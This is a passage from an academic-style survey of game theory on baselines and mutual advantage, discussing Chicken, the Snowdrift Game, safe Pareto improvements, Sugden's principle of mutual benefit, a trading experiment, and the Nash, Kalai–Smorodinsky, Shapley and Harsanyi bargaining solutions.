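In the Snowdrift Game, everyone waits in equilibrium, and the equilibrium and maximin payoffs are both 0. All three drivers still gain when A and B dig while C waits, so neither baseline excludes the free rider.

Many games have several equilibria, however, and then the baseline depends on which one would have come about. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Karpus and Radzvilas give a version with these payoffs:

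| Chicken | Column swerves | Column keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 4, 4 | 1, 10 |
| **Row keeps going** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does best to swerve if the other keeps going and to keep going if the other swerves, so the outcomes with payoffs (10, 1) and (1, 10) are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each driver keeps going with probability 6/7, so they crash with probability 36/49. Each driver's expected payoff is then 10/7, or about 1.43.

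Suppose the drivers consider an agreement that both will swerve, which gives them 4 each. Their gains depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Row's gain | Column's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Row keeps going, Column swerves (10, 1) | −6 | 3 |
| Column keeps going, Row swerves (1, 10) | 3 | −6 |
| Both randomise (10/7, 10/7) | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Maximin payoffs (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The drivers may also disagree about which equilibrium to expect. If each thinks the other would swerve, each compares the agreement with a payoff of 10, and both reject it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that asking them what they expect does not help, because a driver who wants better terms has a reason to claim that she would keep going.

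None of the obvious ways to choose an equilibrium works in general. Taking each player's lowest equilibrium payoff gives 1 each in Chicken, which is the maximin payoff. The equilibrium in which both randomise is a natural choice here because the drivers are in identical positions, but most games are not symmetric. Taking the equilibrium that people already play works when there is a settled practice, but the practice is then compared with itself and so appears to benefit nobody. By that measure, a rule about who gives way on the road would be worth nothing to the drivers who follow it.

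The protection racket has the same problem. A refuses to pay in every equilibrium, but since B loses nothing by burning the barn, he may burn it or spare it. Paying him 5 leaves A 5 better off if B would have burned the barn and 5 worse off if he would have spared it.

### When an inefficient equilibrium makes people think as a team

Bacharach used the equilibrium differently, to explain when people start to ask what "we" should do. His interdependence condition requires that some outcome be better for every player than some Nash equilibrium.

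The second "some" makes the condition easy to meet. In Chicken, no outcome is better for both drivers than either of the equilibria where only one swerves. But both do better if they both swerve than in the equilibrium where they randomise, so the game has interdependence. If the drivers could not randomise, it would not. The Confidence Game has no interdependence whether or not the players can randomise, because every equilibrium gives both players 0 and A can get more only if B gets less.

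The drivers in the Snowdrift Game are interdependent, because all three prefer digging together to waiting together. All three also prefer A and B digging while C waits to everyone waiting. Interdependence may explain why the drivers begin to think as a team, but it does not settle what the team should do.

Karpus and Radzvilas tentatively suggest another trigger. People might look for their own best replies first and turn to team reasoning only when this leaves them with several solutions. That would explain a switch in Hi-Lo and Chicken but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the only solution. There, people might turn to team reasoning because mutual defection is inefficient, and they would then have two definite recommendations to choose between. Karpus and Radzvilas think this fits the finding that about half of the players cooperate. People might also start with team reasoning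 and abandon it when one of them could gain by deviating, which would never happen in Hi-Lo.

These hypotheses are about psychology and leave open whether people *ought* to identify with a group when they would all gain by it. *Team reasoning and the rational choice of payoff-dominant outcomes in games* (2018) argues that playing high in Hi-Lo can be rational for someone who already identifies with the group. But it finds large and probably insurmountable problems in showing that rationality requires her to identify with it, and looks for a moral reason instead.

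### Improving on play that nobody can predict

Two parties can sometimes be sure that a change benefits them both without knowing how they would otherwise have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or hold back, and can do either with or without an army.

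| | Demand, armed | Hold back, armed | Demand, unarmed | Hold back, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Hold back, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Hold back, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both send armies to demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each. A country does better with an army than without one whatever the other does, so the choice is between the two armed options, and that choice is a version of Chicken. Each parliament leaves the choice to a commission of experts because it does not know the best strategy.

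The parliaments can improve on this without predicting what the commissions will do. They can tell the commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war, for instance by cutting the commissioners' pay by as much as a war would have. The commissions would then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices.

| What the commissions would have done | Payoffs | What they do instead | Payoffs |
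|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand, with armies | −3, −3 | Both demand, without armies | 1, 1 |
| One demands and one holds back, with armies | 2, 0 | The same, without armies | 2, 0 |
| Both hold back, with armies | 1, 1 | The same, without armies | 1, 1 |

Neither country is worse off in any row, and both gain 4 if they would otherwise have gone to war. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise one country could attack an unarmed neighbour.

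Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome if the delegates play the game *G*, and let *uᵢ* be the payoffs of the original players. A game *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, with certainty,

*uᵢ*(Π(*G′*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(Π(*G*)) for every player *i*

The improvement is strict if there is also some chance that a player does strictly better. The definition requires assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another, but not probabilities for how the delegates would play *G*. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose a strictly dominated strategy, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in strategy names and payoff scales.

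The result depends mostly on the second assumption. Commissioners who know that an unarmed clash does their countries no harm might make demands more often than they would have with armies. A country that would have got 2 because the other held back could then end up with 1, and the improvement would no longer be safe. The parliaments therefore have to make the simulated loss matter to the commissioners as much as a real one would.

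Sometimes only one player has to change her instructions. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource that the second controls. The first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, and adjusts its goals so that the rest of its problem looks the same as before. The second robot can then stop guarding the resource, and both owners gain.

A safe Pareto improvement preserves the division the original game would have produced. A country that would have backed down still gives up the desert, and someone who would have paid a racketeer still pays. A safe Pareto improvement can also include a free rider. Drivers in the Snowdrift Game would wait by default, so an agreement that A and B dig while C waits is a safe Pareto improvement.

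### Later work on safe improvements

Players may have definite beliefs about how the others will behave and still fail to coordinate. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this case in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their example, two people have AI assistants agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person may insist on their favourite slot because they are confident enough that the other will give way, in which case both get 0.

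The assistants are programs that can read each other's code, so they can renegotiate. A renegotiating program checks whether the other program renegotiates too, then works out what the two default programs would have done. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it plays its default. For example, if the defaults would have chosen the first and second slots, both programs might switch to the third.

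A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of weakening her bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that she has no reason to refuse if she is certain that others will not punish her for being willing. Under similar assumptions, she does at least as well by accepting any renegotiation that gives her her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example this payoff is 1, so both players can expect at least 1, though possibly no more, even if they have not agreed on a particular improvement.

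The result extends to any number of players, because a player can treat all the others as one counterpart, but it is of little use in the Snowdrift Game. Every outcome in which someone digs is efficient, including the one where A digs alone and gets −2, so her lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is below the 0 she can guarantee by waiting.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) develops safe improvements that rely on commitments the parties can check afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who chooses a game for others to play. Whether it is better to let two people play Chicken or give them $5 each depends on how they would play Chicken, but for some pairs of games the chooser can tell which is better without knowing how people would play them. The same reasoning can compare sets of rules for an auction or a vote when each set has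 several equilibria.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld improve Chicken by bringing in an outsider. In their version, if only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. The total payoff is −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise.

Instead of driving, each driver secretly writes "swerve" or "keep going". If both write "keep going", then instead of crashing they take an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. Otherwise they take the payoffs that driving would have given them. An outsider who thinks that both might write "keep going" should be willing to pay something for this promise, and the drivers split the price. This adds the same bonus to every outcome of the original game, so both gain however they would have played. If each driver keeps going with probability 1/6, as in the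 equilibrium where both randomise, both keep going with probability 1/36, so the promise is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The drivers must not learn the price before they choose, because they could infer from it what the outsider expects.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if players can pay one another, any game with any number of players has a safe improvement as long as none of the possible default outcomes has the highest possible total payoff. But a game may have many safe improvements, and each player may prefer a different one. In simulations of randomly generated two-player games, payments made safe improvements much more common but also made it harder for the players to agree on one.

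### When everyone can refuse

What would happen without a deal may be easier to identify if people can turn the deal down. In Isoni and colleagues' model of voluntary interaction, each of *n* players in turn either continues or resets, and a single reset gives every player a fixed outside option. Players cannot use threats or promises to push one another into the interaction, because they can only continue or reset before it begins.

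In such a game, any practice that gives every player more than their outside option meets both of Sugden's conditions. Let *oᵢ* be player *i*'s outside option and *s* the profile in which everyone consents and then follows the practice, so *uᵢ*(*s*) > *oᵢ* for every player.

Player *i* can guarantee *oᵢ* by resetting. She cannot guarantee more, because any other player can reset too. Her maximin payoff is therefore *oᵢ*, and the gain condition holds.

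For the participation condition, take any subgroup *G* smaller than the whole. At least one player is outside it, and that player can reset. Every member *j* of *G* would then get *oⱼ*, so

*vⱼ*(*G*) ≤ *oⱼ* < *uⱼ*(*s*) for every *j* in *G*

where *vⱼ*(*G*) is the lowest payoff that the players outside *G* could leave her with. The participation condition requires only one member of each subgroup to have something to lose, and here every member does.

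A free rider therefore passes the test if the others need her consent. Suppose three people own a house whose roof needs a repair worth 4 to each of them. The repair costs 6, and the builder will not start until all three have signed. A and B pay 3 each, and C signs but pays nothing. The payoffs are 1, 1 and 4, as when two drivers dig, but now A and B would each lose their gain of 1 if C refused to sign. The repair is a mutually beneficial practice, and C contributes only her signature. This resembles the case in which C contributes by not blocking the road, except that here the others do need her agreement.

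The ordinary snowdrift does not fit this model, because if C refused, A and B could still dig and get 1 each rather than return to 0. One refusal is enough to end a two-player deal, but with three or more players the others can often go ahead with a smaller deal. The model leaves this possibility out.

Sugden's Principle of Mutual Benefit, from *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is the rule that people who enter an interaction ought to follow the usual practice. In Isoni and colleagues' formal statement, it applies only if people almost always follow the same practice and everyone knows this. Nobody has to enter, so a passenger need not hail a taxi and a driver need not stop. If the driver is rude, the passenger owes no tip.

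Isoni and colleagues infer benefit from choice, since the principle itself does not mention it. If a player knows the usual practice and enters anyway, they infer that she prefers the result of that practice to her outside option. If the practice is that A and B dig while C waits, and all three drivers enter, the principle requires A and B to dig. Read literally, it would also forbid C to help, although the paper suggests relaxing it to allow more generous behaviour, such as a larger tip than usual.

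### A trading experiment

The principle makes unusual predictions about someone who would have a chance to cheat:

| Her profit from honest trade | Her profit from cheating | What self-interest recommends | What the principle recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Higher still | Enter and cheat | Enter and trade honestly |
| Negative | Positive | Enter and cheat | Stay out |

In the theoretical model, a person who breaks the practice bears a moral cost, which is zero if no more than half of the others are honest and may rise as more of them are. The model therefore also predicts "crowding in". A penalty for cheating makes some people honest out of self-interest, so honest trade becomes more common, which raises the moral cost of cheating for everyone else. Many critics of markets expect the opposite, that material incentives drive out moral motives.

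Isoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 204 people from the University of East Anglia. In each round, an owner had a painting that was worth nothing to her and between £9.50 and £13.50 to a buyer. The price was between £3 and £11, and delivery cost the owner between £0.50 and £4.50. Both players knew the price, but only the buyer knew the painting's value to him and only the owner knew the delivery cost. If either stayed out, both got nothing.

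If both entered, the computer enforced the exchange with a probability of 70% in one market and 30% in another. Otherwise, one of them had to send the money or the painting first, and the other could then complete the trade or keep everything. Before deciding whether to enter, players learned whether they would be able to cheat. Those who could not cheat did not know whether their partner could. People played 60 rounds in anonymous groups of four, with a random partner from the group each round, and played in both markets in random order.

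| | Exchange enforced 70% of the time | Exchange enforced 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Entered: could not cheat, honest trade profitable** | | |
| Owners | 70% | 45% |
| Buyers | 55% | 30% |
| **Entered: could cheat, honest trade profitable** | | |
| Owners | 94% | 91% |
| Buyers | 93% | 91% |
| **Entered: could cheat, honest trade a loss** | | |
| Owners | 41% | 46% |
| Buyers | 47% | 50% |
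| **Completed the trade: could cheat, honest trade profitable** | | |
| Owners | 42% | 41% |
| Buyers | 32% | 33% |

People who could not cheat behaved as self-interest would suggest, entering more often in the safer market and almost never when even an honest trade would have cost them money. But people who could cheat often did not. Of those who could profit only by cheating, 50% to 59% stayed out. Of those who would gain from an honest trade, 32% to 42% completed it when they could have kept everything.

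There was no crowding in. Honest trades made up 70.2% of exchanges in the safer market and 42.7% in the other, but only because the computer enforced more of them. When the owner could cheat, 38.5% of exchanges were honest in both markets, and when the buyer could cheat, 29.0% and 28.9% were. Isoni and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a single norm of honest trade across both markets. They also say that a difference may have been harder to detect because the same people played in both.

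Honesty also declined with experience. Among owners who could gain from honest trade, the share who completed it fell from 55.1% in the first 20 rounds to 31.1% in the last 20. Among buyers, it fell from 40.1% to 26.2%.

The results are good evidence that many people will give up money to avoid cheating someone they have agreed to trade with, but weaker evidence for the principle itself. Of the 915 exchanges in which someone could cheat, 305 were honest, so people who were free to choose did not "almost always" trade honestly. Isoni and colleagues put conformity at 64% by including the exchanges that the computer enforced. Reluctance to take a partner's money would also explain why people stayed out or completed trades. The prediction of crowding in would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but it failed. The experiment predates the final version of the model, and its designers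 describe the experiment as relevant evidence rather than a direct test.

Earlier field evidence gives more support to crowding in. The economist John List found that after a professional grading service was announced, local dealers at sports-card shows became more honest about the quality of what they sold, while dealers from elsewhere hardly changed. List attributed this to the locals' concern for their reputations. Isoni and colleagues note that a stronger moral motive could also have contributed, but the two effects can't be separated using his data.

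The experiment used a two-player game, so it cannot show how people treat a third party who contributes nothing or how that party affects a deal between the other two. Its groups of four only supplied partners for pairs, so every cheat harmed the one person who had trusted her. With three players, A and B might refuse a deal that lets C free-ride, even though they would each lose 1 by refusing. Or they might agree but feel less bound by the deal than two traders who both contribute. It would also matter whether A felt obliged to B alone or to C as well.

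### The status quo and its critics

A reset returns everyone to where they were before, so the outside options in this model are the status quo. Sugden makes the status quo his general baseline in *The Community of Advantage*, which defends markets as institutions that everybody has reason to accept. He wants to show each person, "looking ahead from where she is now", that she can expect to benefit, and he wants the argument to hold whenever it is made. Because markets can ruin people through bad luck, he adds a system of social insurance paid for by compulsory taxes.

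A status quo baseline takes people's present holdings as given, however they acquired them. Suppose B took A's field by force ten years ago and now offers to rent it to her for 3 a year. Each year's harvest is worth 5 to her. Both gain compared with the status quo, in which she has no field, but she is 3 a year worse off than if he had never taken it. Whether the rental counts as mutually beneficial or exploitative therefore depends on whether the baseline is set before or after he took the field.

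Guala, in *Behavioural Politics*, objects that people do not see the status quo as Sugden does. His example is Jack, who has worked in a car factory for many years for €20,000 a year and loses his job when production moves to Romania. Sugden would have Jack take an unbiased look at his prospects from his current position, without a job. Suppose Jack receives a benefit of €8,000, which is more than no income but €12,000 less than the wage he is used to. He will probably see it as a loss and may reject a social contract that offers him no more. Sugden follows the philosopher David Hume in wanting institutions that suit people as they are, so Guala thinks Sugden cannot dismiss Jack's reaction as a mistake.

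But as Guala also points out, letting expectations set the baseline would entitle people to less compensation for the same misfortune if they were used to having less. Jack's niece Jill has rarely had a permanent job and expects less than he does, so she would be entitled to less than Jack only because she has always been poorer.

Guala also objects that Sugden's baseline requires everyone to gain something but does not determine how much redistribution this takes. He expects the amount to depend on what dissatisfied citizens can extract by threatening to reject existing institutions, so that the lucky would fund social insurance to keep the peace. Sugden denies that the contributions of the rich are merely protection money. He quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that people's talents are valuable only within a large society, which creates a surplus available for redistribution.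 Guala replies that this would justify far more redistribution than Sugden wants. If the footballer Lionel Messi owed 99% of his income to the existence of fans, nearly all of it could be redistributed, except what he needed as an incentive to play.

Sugden's main reply to his critics is that a fair baseline is incompatible with how markets work. Like the economist Friedrich Hayek, he thinks markets are useful because they reward people for noticing changes that others have missed. For this to work, people who guess wrong must be able to lose, even when they are not to blame. If the state kept restoring a fair starting point, it would remove the incentive to look ahead. Sugden therefore thinks support for markets must rest on people continuing to expect to benefit, relative to a baseline that changes over time and that no abstract principle of fairness can justify. He also addresses his advice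 to people deciding what to accept now, not to an impartial planner who could start again.

This is a reasonable answer to Jack, whose loss came from a change in the market. It is less convincing about the stolen field, because returning the field to A would not discourage anyone from anticipating changes in prices. Brennan and Kliemt argue in *Sugden's community of advantage* that, without substantive assumptions, Sugden must either take the detached "view from nowhere" he rejects or rely implicitly on non-negotiable norms of respect between people.

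The consent model also needs such norms. It keeps threats out of the game, but it does not restrict what people do before the game starts. Suppose B dams A's stream on Monday and offers to sell water to her on Tuesday. Her outside option on Tuesday is a dry field, so both gain from the sale, and B never has to threaten her. Without the dam, she would not have needed to buy water. To exclude the sale, one has to say that B had no right to build the dam.

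## How much each gains: measures of mutual advantage and bargaining solutions

Comparing payoffs with a baseline shows only whether each player gains, whichever baseline is used. In the Snowdrift Game, all three drivers gain whether they all dig (2, 2, 2) or C free rides (1, 1, 4). The total payoff cannot rank these outcomes because it is 6 whenever anyone digs, even when A digs alone and loses 2. A ranking must depend on how much each driver gains.

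### The smallest share

Karpus and Radzvilas compare each player's gain with the largest gain the game could give her. Let *rᵢ* be her reference point, which is their name for a baseline, and *Mᵢ* the highest payoff she gets in any outcome. Her individual advantage at a strategy profile *s* is

*aᵢ*(*s*) = (*uᵢ*(*s*) − *rᵢ*) / (*Mᵢ* − *rᵢ*)

One measure of mutual advantage rescales each player's payoffs so that her reference point is 0 and her best outcome is 100. The rescaled payoff is her individual advantage, and the mutual advantage of an outcome is the smallest individual advantage in the group. If two players have individual advantages of 30 and 20, their mutual advantage is 20, because only the first player gets the extra 10. The best outcome for the team is the one with the highest mutual advantage among those that give every player at least her maximin payoff.

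With a reference point of 0, the drivers' outcomes score as follows. Each driver's best payoff is 4.

| Who digs | Payoffs | Individual advantage | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | −2, 4, 4 | −50, 100, 100 | Excluded, because A is below her maximin payoff |
| A and B | 1, 1, 4 | 25, 25, 100 | 25 |
| A, B and C | 2, 2, 2 | 50, 50, 50 | 50 |

The measure ranks free riding below sharing the work but does not exclude it. If C could not dig, a team of all three would still choose the outcome with payoffs 1, 1 and 4.

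The measure does not depend on who contributes. When two neighbours lift the fallen tree and the third stays at home, the payoffs are 3, 3 and 4, and with a reference point of 0 the score is 75. It is also 75 when all three lift and get 3 each. Neither arrangement satisfies Sugden's participation condition. The tie also shows that gains above the smallest do not affect the score, since the first arrangement is better for one neighbour and worse for nobody. Karpus and Radzvilas prove only that no other outcome is better for everyone than the one their measure selects.

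One reason to focus on the player who gains least is that someone who gains little from a team's plan could reasonably refuse to take part, however much the others gain. Karpus and Radzvilas (2014), in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, compared averaging payoffs with utilitarianism, which critics accuse of ignoring the separateness of persons.

### Three reference points

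Karpus and Radzvilas consider three possible reference points: a player's worst payoff anywhere in the game, her worst payoff when everyone plays a rationalizable strategy, and her maximin payoff. In the Snowdrift Game these are −2, 0 and 0. Measuring from −2 raises every score, to 33 when nobody digs, 50 when two drivers dig and 67 when all three dig. The order stays the same, but drivers who do nothing for one another appear to have a third of the possible advantage.

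In the High Maximin game, the outcome the measure selects depends on the reference point. The maximin payoffs are 9 for Row and 0 for Column, while the worst payoff and the worst rationalizable payoff are 0 for both players.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Score from 0 | Score from the maximin payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (up, left) | 10, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| (down, right) | 9, 10 | 90 | 0 |
| (down, left) | 9, 0 | 0 | 0 |

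The remaining outcome, (up, right), gives Row 0, which is below his maximin payoff. The best outcome is (down, right) if gains are measured from 0 and (up, left) if they are measured from the maximin payoffs. Only (up, left) passes Sugden's test. If the players may randomise, the payoff Column can guarantee rises to 10/11 and the score of (up, left) falls to 1 out of 100, though it is still the highest.

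Karpus and Radzvilas use the worst rationalizable payoff in their examples, and it gives the more sensible choice here. But Row's score of 90 at (down, right) comes entirely from the 9 he could have had without Column. The measure then ranks how well the game turns out for each player, which may be what a team wants to know, rather than how much each gains from cooperating.

### Nash's solution

Bargaining theory has an older way of dividing gains. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who could cooperate in several ways, and looked for the deal they should expect if they were equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed. Neither can affect the other without consent. If they fail to agree, they get their payoffs at the disagreement point, which Nash set to 0. Since either can refuse, these are also their maximin payoffs, as with the vetoes in the model of voluntary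 interaction.

Nash's example is two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him for things worth 20, and Jack gives up things worth 4 to him for things worth 9. Their gains are 12 and 5, which multiply to 60. No other swap or lottery over swaps gives a higher product.

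Nash did not assume that people multiply their gains. He derived the rule from these assumptions:

- They do not settle for a deal if another would be better for both.
- If the possible gains are the same for both, they gain equally.
- If some possible deals disappear but the one they would have chosen remains, they still choose it.
- Rescaling one person's payoffs does not change the deal, because the numbers represent the same preferences.

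The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains and rescales each person's payoffs so that both gain 1 from it. No deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and otherwise gave the deal (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1.

On a graph of the two gains, all the possible deals therefore lie on or below the line where the gains add up to 2. Nash drew a square that contains them all, has one side on that line and is symmetrical between the two people. If every point in the square were a possible deal, the first two assumptions would lead to (1, 1). Removing the points that are not possible deals does not remove (1, 1), so by the third assumption it is still the choice.

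Because rescaling makes no difference, the gains of 12 and 5 do not show that Bill did better than Jack.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, found that the first assumption is unnecessary if both people must gain, which is Sugden's gain condition with the disagreement point as the baseline. Suppose a rule always wastes half the possible gains, and every possible deal then shrinks to half its size. The old settlement is still possible, so the rule should still choose it. But halving all the payoffs only changes their scale, so the rule should also choose half the old settlement. Both can be true only if the old settlement gave neither person any gain, which the gain condition rules out.

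### Dividing by what each could hope for

The third assumption is the most controversial. Suppose Row and Column can divide 10 between them in any way. Nash's solution gives them 5 each. If Column then loses the ability to benefit from anything above 5, the solution stays at (5, 5), although Column now gets her maximum and Row gets half of his.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a different set of four assumptions also leads to a single solution. It replaces the third assumption with the requirement that if the most one player could get rises for every payoff the other might have, that player must not end up worse off. In the resulting solution, both players get the same fraction of the largest gain they could make without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Row could gain at most 10 and Column at most 5, so Row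 gets twice as much as Column, 6.67 compared with 3.33.

The most Bill can gain without leaving Jack worse off than before the trade is 18, and the most Jack can gain without leaving Bill worse off is 8.5. Nash's solution gives Bill 67% of his maximum gain and Jack 59% of his. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 62%, which they can achieve by making the same swap as in Nash's solution, except that Jack keeps his knife with probability 4/29.

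Gauthier reached a similar rule in *Morals by Agreement* by comparing people's concessions. Each person first claims the most she could get without making the others withdraw, and her concession is the fraction of her possible gain that she then gives up. He argued that rational people would choose the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Someone who gets 62% of her possible gain concedes 38%, so minimising the largest concession is the same as maximising the smallest fraction of possible gain that anyone gets. With two people, this gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

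Karpus and Radzvilas's rule has the same form as Gauthier's but uses different inputs. Gauthier measures gains from a starting point that satisfies his proviso, and excludes claims that the others would have no reason to accept. Karpus and Radzvilas use a player's best payoff in the whole game, even if it comes from an outcome that leaves someone else below her maximin payoff.

### What happens if the drivers disagree

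With more than two players, Nash's solution maximises the product of everyone's gains, assuming that they all get their disagreement payoffs unless everyone agrees. If the drivers would otherwise wait, the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0). The product is 8 when all three dig and 4 when C free rides, and no lottery gives more than 8. Nash's solution therefore gives each driver 2, as do the other two rules.

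But if A and B would dig without C, the disagreement point is (1, 1, 4), where 4 is C's payoff from walking away. These payoffs already add up to 6, the most the drivers can get in total, so no driver can gain unless another loses.

The drivers may also be unsure what would happen. If A and B would dig without C with probability *q*, the expected disagreement payoffs are *q*, *q* and 4*q*. Agreement adds 6 − 6*q* to the total, and Nash's solution divides this equally:

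| Probability that A and B would dig anyway | Disagreement payoffs | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 4 |

The bargaining solution divides only the gains from agreeing. Anything C could get without an agreement is hers before the bargaining begins, even if she would get it by free riding.

### Threats

Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining assumes that neither side can hurt the other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended it to players who can hurt each other. A 1950 paper by Nash with the same title had already derived a solution for such games, both from assumptions about the result and from a model of the negotiation.

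In the 1953 theory, each player first commits to a threat, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. The theory is simplest when the players can pay each other in money that both value equally. They then choose the outcome with the highest total payoff, *W*, and divide equally what they save by not carrying out their threats. If the threats would leave them with *d₁* and *d₂*, their final payoffs are

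(*W* + *d₁* − *d₂*) / 2 and (*W* − *d₁* + *d₂*) / 2

The first player therefore wants to maximize *d₁* − *d₂*, and the second wants to minimize it. Choosing threats is a zero-sum game over this difference, and each player's best threat is a maximin strategy in that game.

In the protection racket, B's best threat is to burn the barn and A's is to refuse to pay. If both carried out their threats, A would get −10 and B would get 0. The highest total payoff is 0, so Nash's solution gives −5 to A and 5 to B, which matches the price of 5 in the example. If burning the barn cost B 1, the disagreement payoffs would be −10 and −1, and A would pay 4.5. B would then rather not burn the barn if A refused to pay, but the theory assumes that he has bound himself to do it.

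If B has no right to burn the barn, B has no threat and A pays nothing. The theory determines how much a threat is worth, but not whether anyone may make it.

### Solutions that account for subgroups

Unlike Nash's product rule, Lloyd Shapley's value, introduced in 1953, takes account of what A and B could do together without C. A player's Shapley value is the average amount she adds to the worth of the group when the players join one at a time, with all orders equally likely. In the Snowdrift Game a single driver is worth 0, a pair 2 and all three 6, so the first to join adds 0, the second 2 and the third 4. Each driver is equally likely to be in any position, so each gets the average, 2.

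Because these worths assume the worst of the outsiders, the value is also affected by threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose again that C can block the road at a cost of 1 to herself. A and B can no longer guarantee themselves 2 by digging, so they are worth 0 together, while a pair that includes C is still worth 2. C now adds 6 if she joins last and 2 if she joins second, so her value rises from 2 to 2.67, and A and B get 1.67 each.

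The economist John Harsanyi's 1963 bargaining model corrects this by letting every subgroup choose a threat against the remaining players, as the two players do in Nash's theory. Each side tries to make its own total exceed the other's by as much as possible. If A and B oppose C, digging would give them a total of 2 and C 4, so by this standard they do better to wait. C then has no benefit to cancel, and blocking would only lower her own payoff by 1. Each subgroup smaller than the whole is therefore worth 0, and the three drivers get 2 each whether or not C can block.

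If A and B carried out their threat to wait, they would give up 2 between them to deny C 4. In Chander's model, the two drivers left behind use the same threat to bring C back.

Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman define a value for strategic games without first assigning a worth to each coalition. They measure a coalition's threat power by the largest difference it can guarantee between its own total payoff and that of the remaining players. To get a player's value, they average the threat powers of the coalitions she belongs to within each coalition size, then average the results across sizes. For a driver, the three averages are 0, 0 and 6, so the value is 2.

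Kohlberg and Neyman derive this formula from a few assumptions. One is that everyone receives the same amount if no subgroup can guarantee itself more than its complement gets. This immediately gives the solution to the Snowdrift Game. Another assumption is that a player who affects nobody and always gets 0 in the game receives 0, so the villager at her window does not change the drivers' payoffs.

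The passenger asleep in A's car does change the shares, because she gains 4 from the digging. The total becomes 10 and the value gives each of the four people 2.5, so the passenger pays each driver 0.5. This treats her gain as something to share, although she never asked for the digging.

| Method | Use of maximin reasoning | Payoffs of A, B and C if C can block |
|---|---|---|
| Karpus and Radzvilas | Nobody may get less than her maximin payoff | 2, 2, 2 |
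| Nash's 1950 solution, if all would otherwise wait | Only through the disagreement point | 2, 2, 2 |
| Shapley value | A coalition's worth is the total it can guarantee | 1.67, 1.67, 2.67 |
| Harsanyi, Kohlberg and Neyman | A subgroup maximises its guaranteed lead over its complement | 2, 2, 2 |

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Subtracting one side's total from the other's requires a common unit, as does adding payoffs. Karpus and Radzvilas don't use one, but they treat 50% of one player's possible gain as equal to 50% of another's. They argue that this compares how far the players' interests advance within the game, not how well off the players are.

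*Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas, 2016) defends this practice at length. It is a version of the "zero-one rule", which sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the rule is the only legitimate way to compare how fully people's preferences are satisfied, but he meant the best and worst of everything a person can conceive of, and explicitly not the options in a single decision.

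Critics object that people's stakes differ. The economist Ken Binmore imagines a jaded Eve, who barely prefers the best option to the worst, and a young Adam, for whom the difference is enormous. Binmore sees no sense in a method that treats them equally. Rawls worried that a person who is pleased with less would seem better satisfied than others. Radzvilas, following Hausman, replies that these objections presuppose a way to compare people's well-being. If there is one, the players can use it to rescale their shares; otherwise, the claim that Adam has more at stake is meaningless.

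The reply shows that the shares are well defined, but not that they deserve equal weight. Suppose the villager gains 0.01 from watching exactly two people dig. When all three drivers dig, she gains nothing, so the mutual advantage for the group of four is 0. When A and B dig and C waits, it is 25. If the players cannot randomise, the measure selects free riding because of the villager's gain of 0.01. Nash's product has the same problem, since it is 0 when all three dig and 0.04 when only A and B dig. If the villager were indifferent, the formula would divide by 0, which is why the measure selects nothing for a group with an indifferent member.

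A method that ignores the scale of people's payoffs cannot give less weight to someone whose stake is trivial. Methods that could, such as Kohlberg and Neyman's, need payoffs measured in a common unit.

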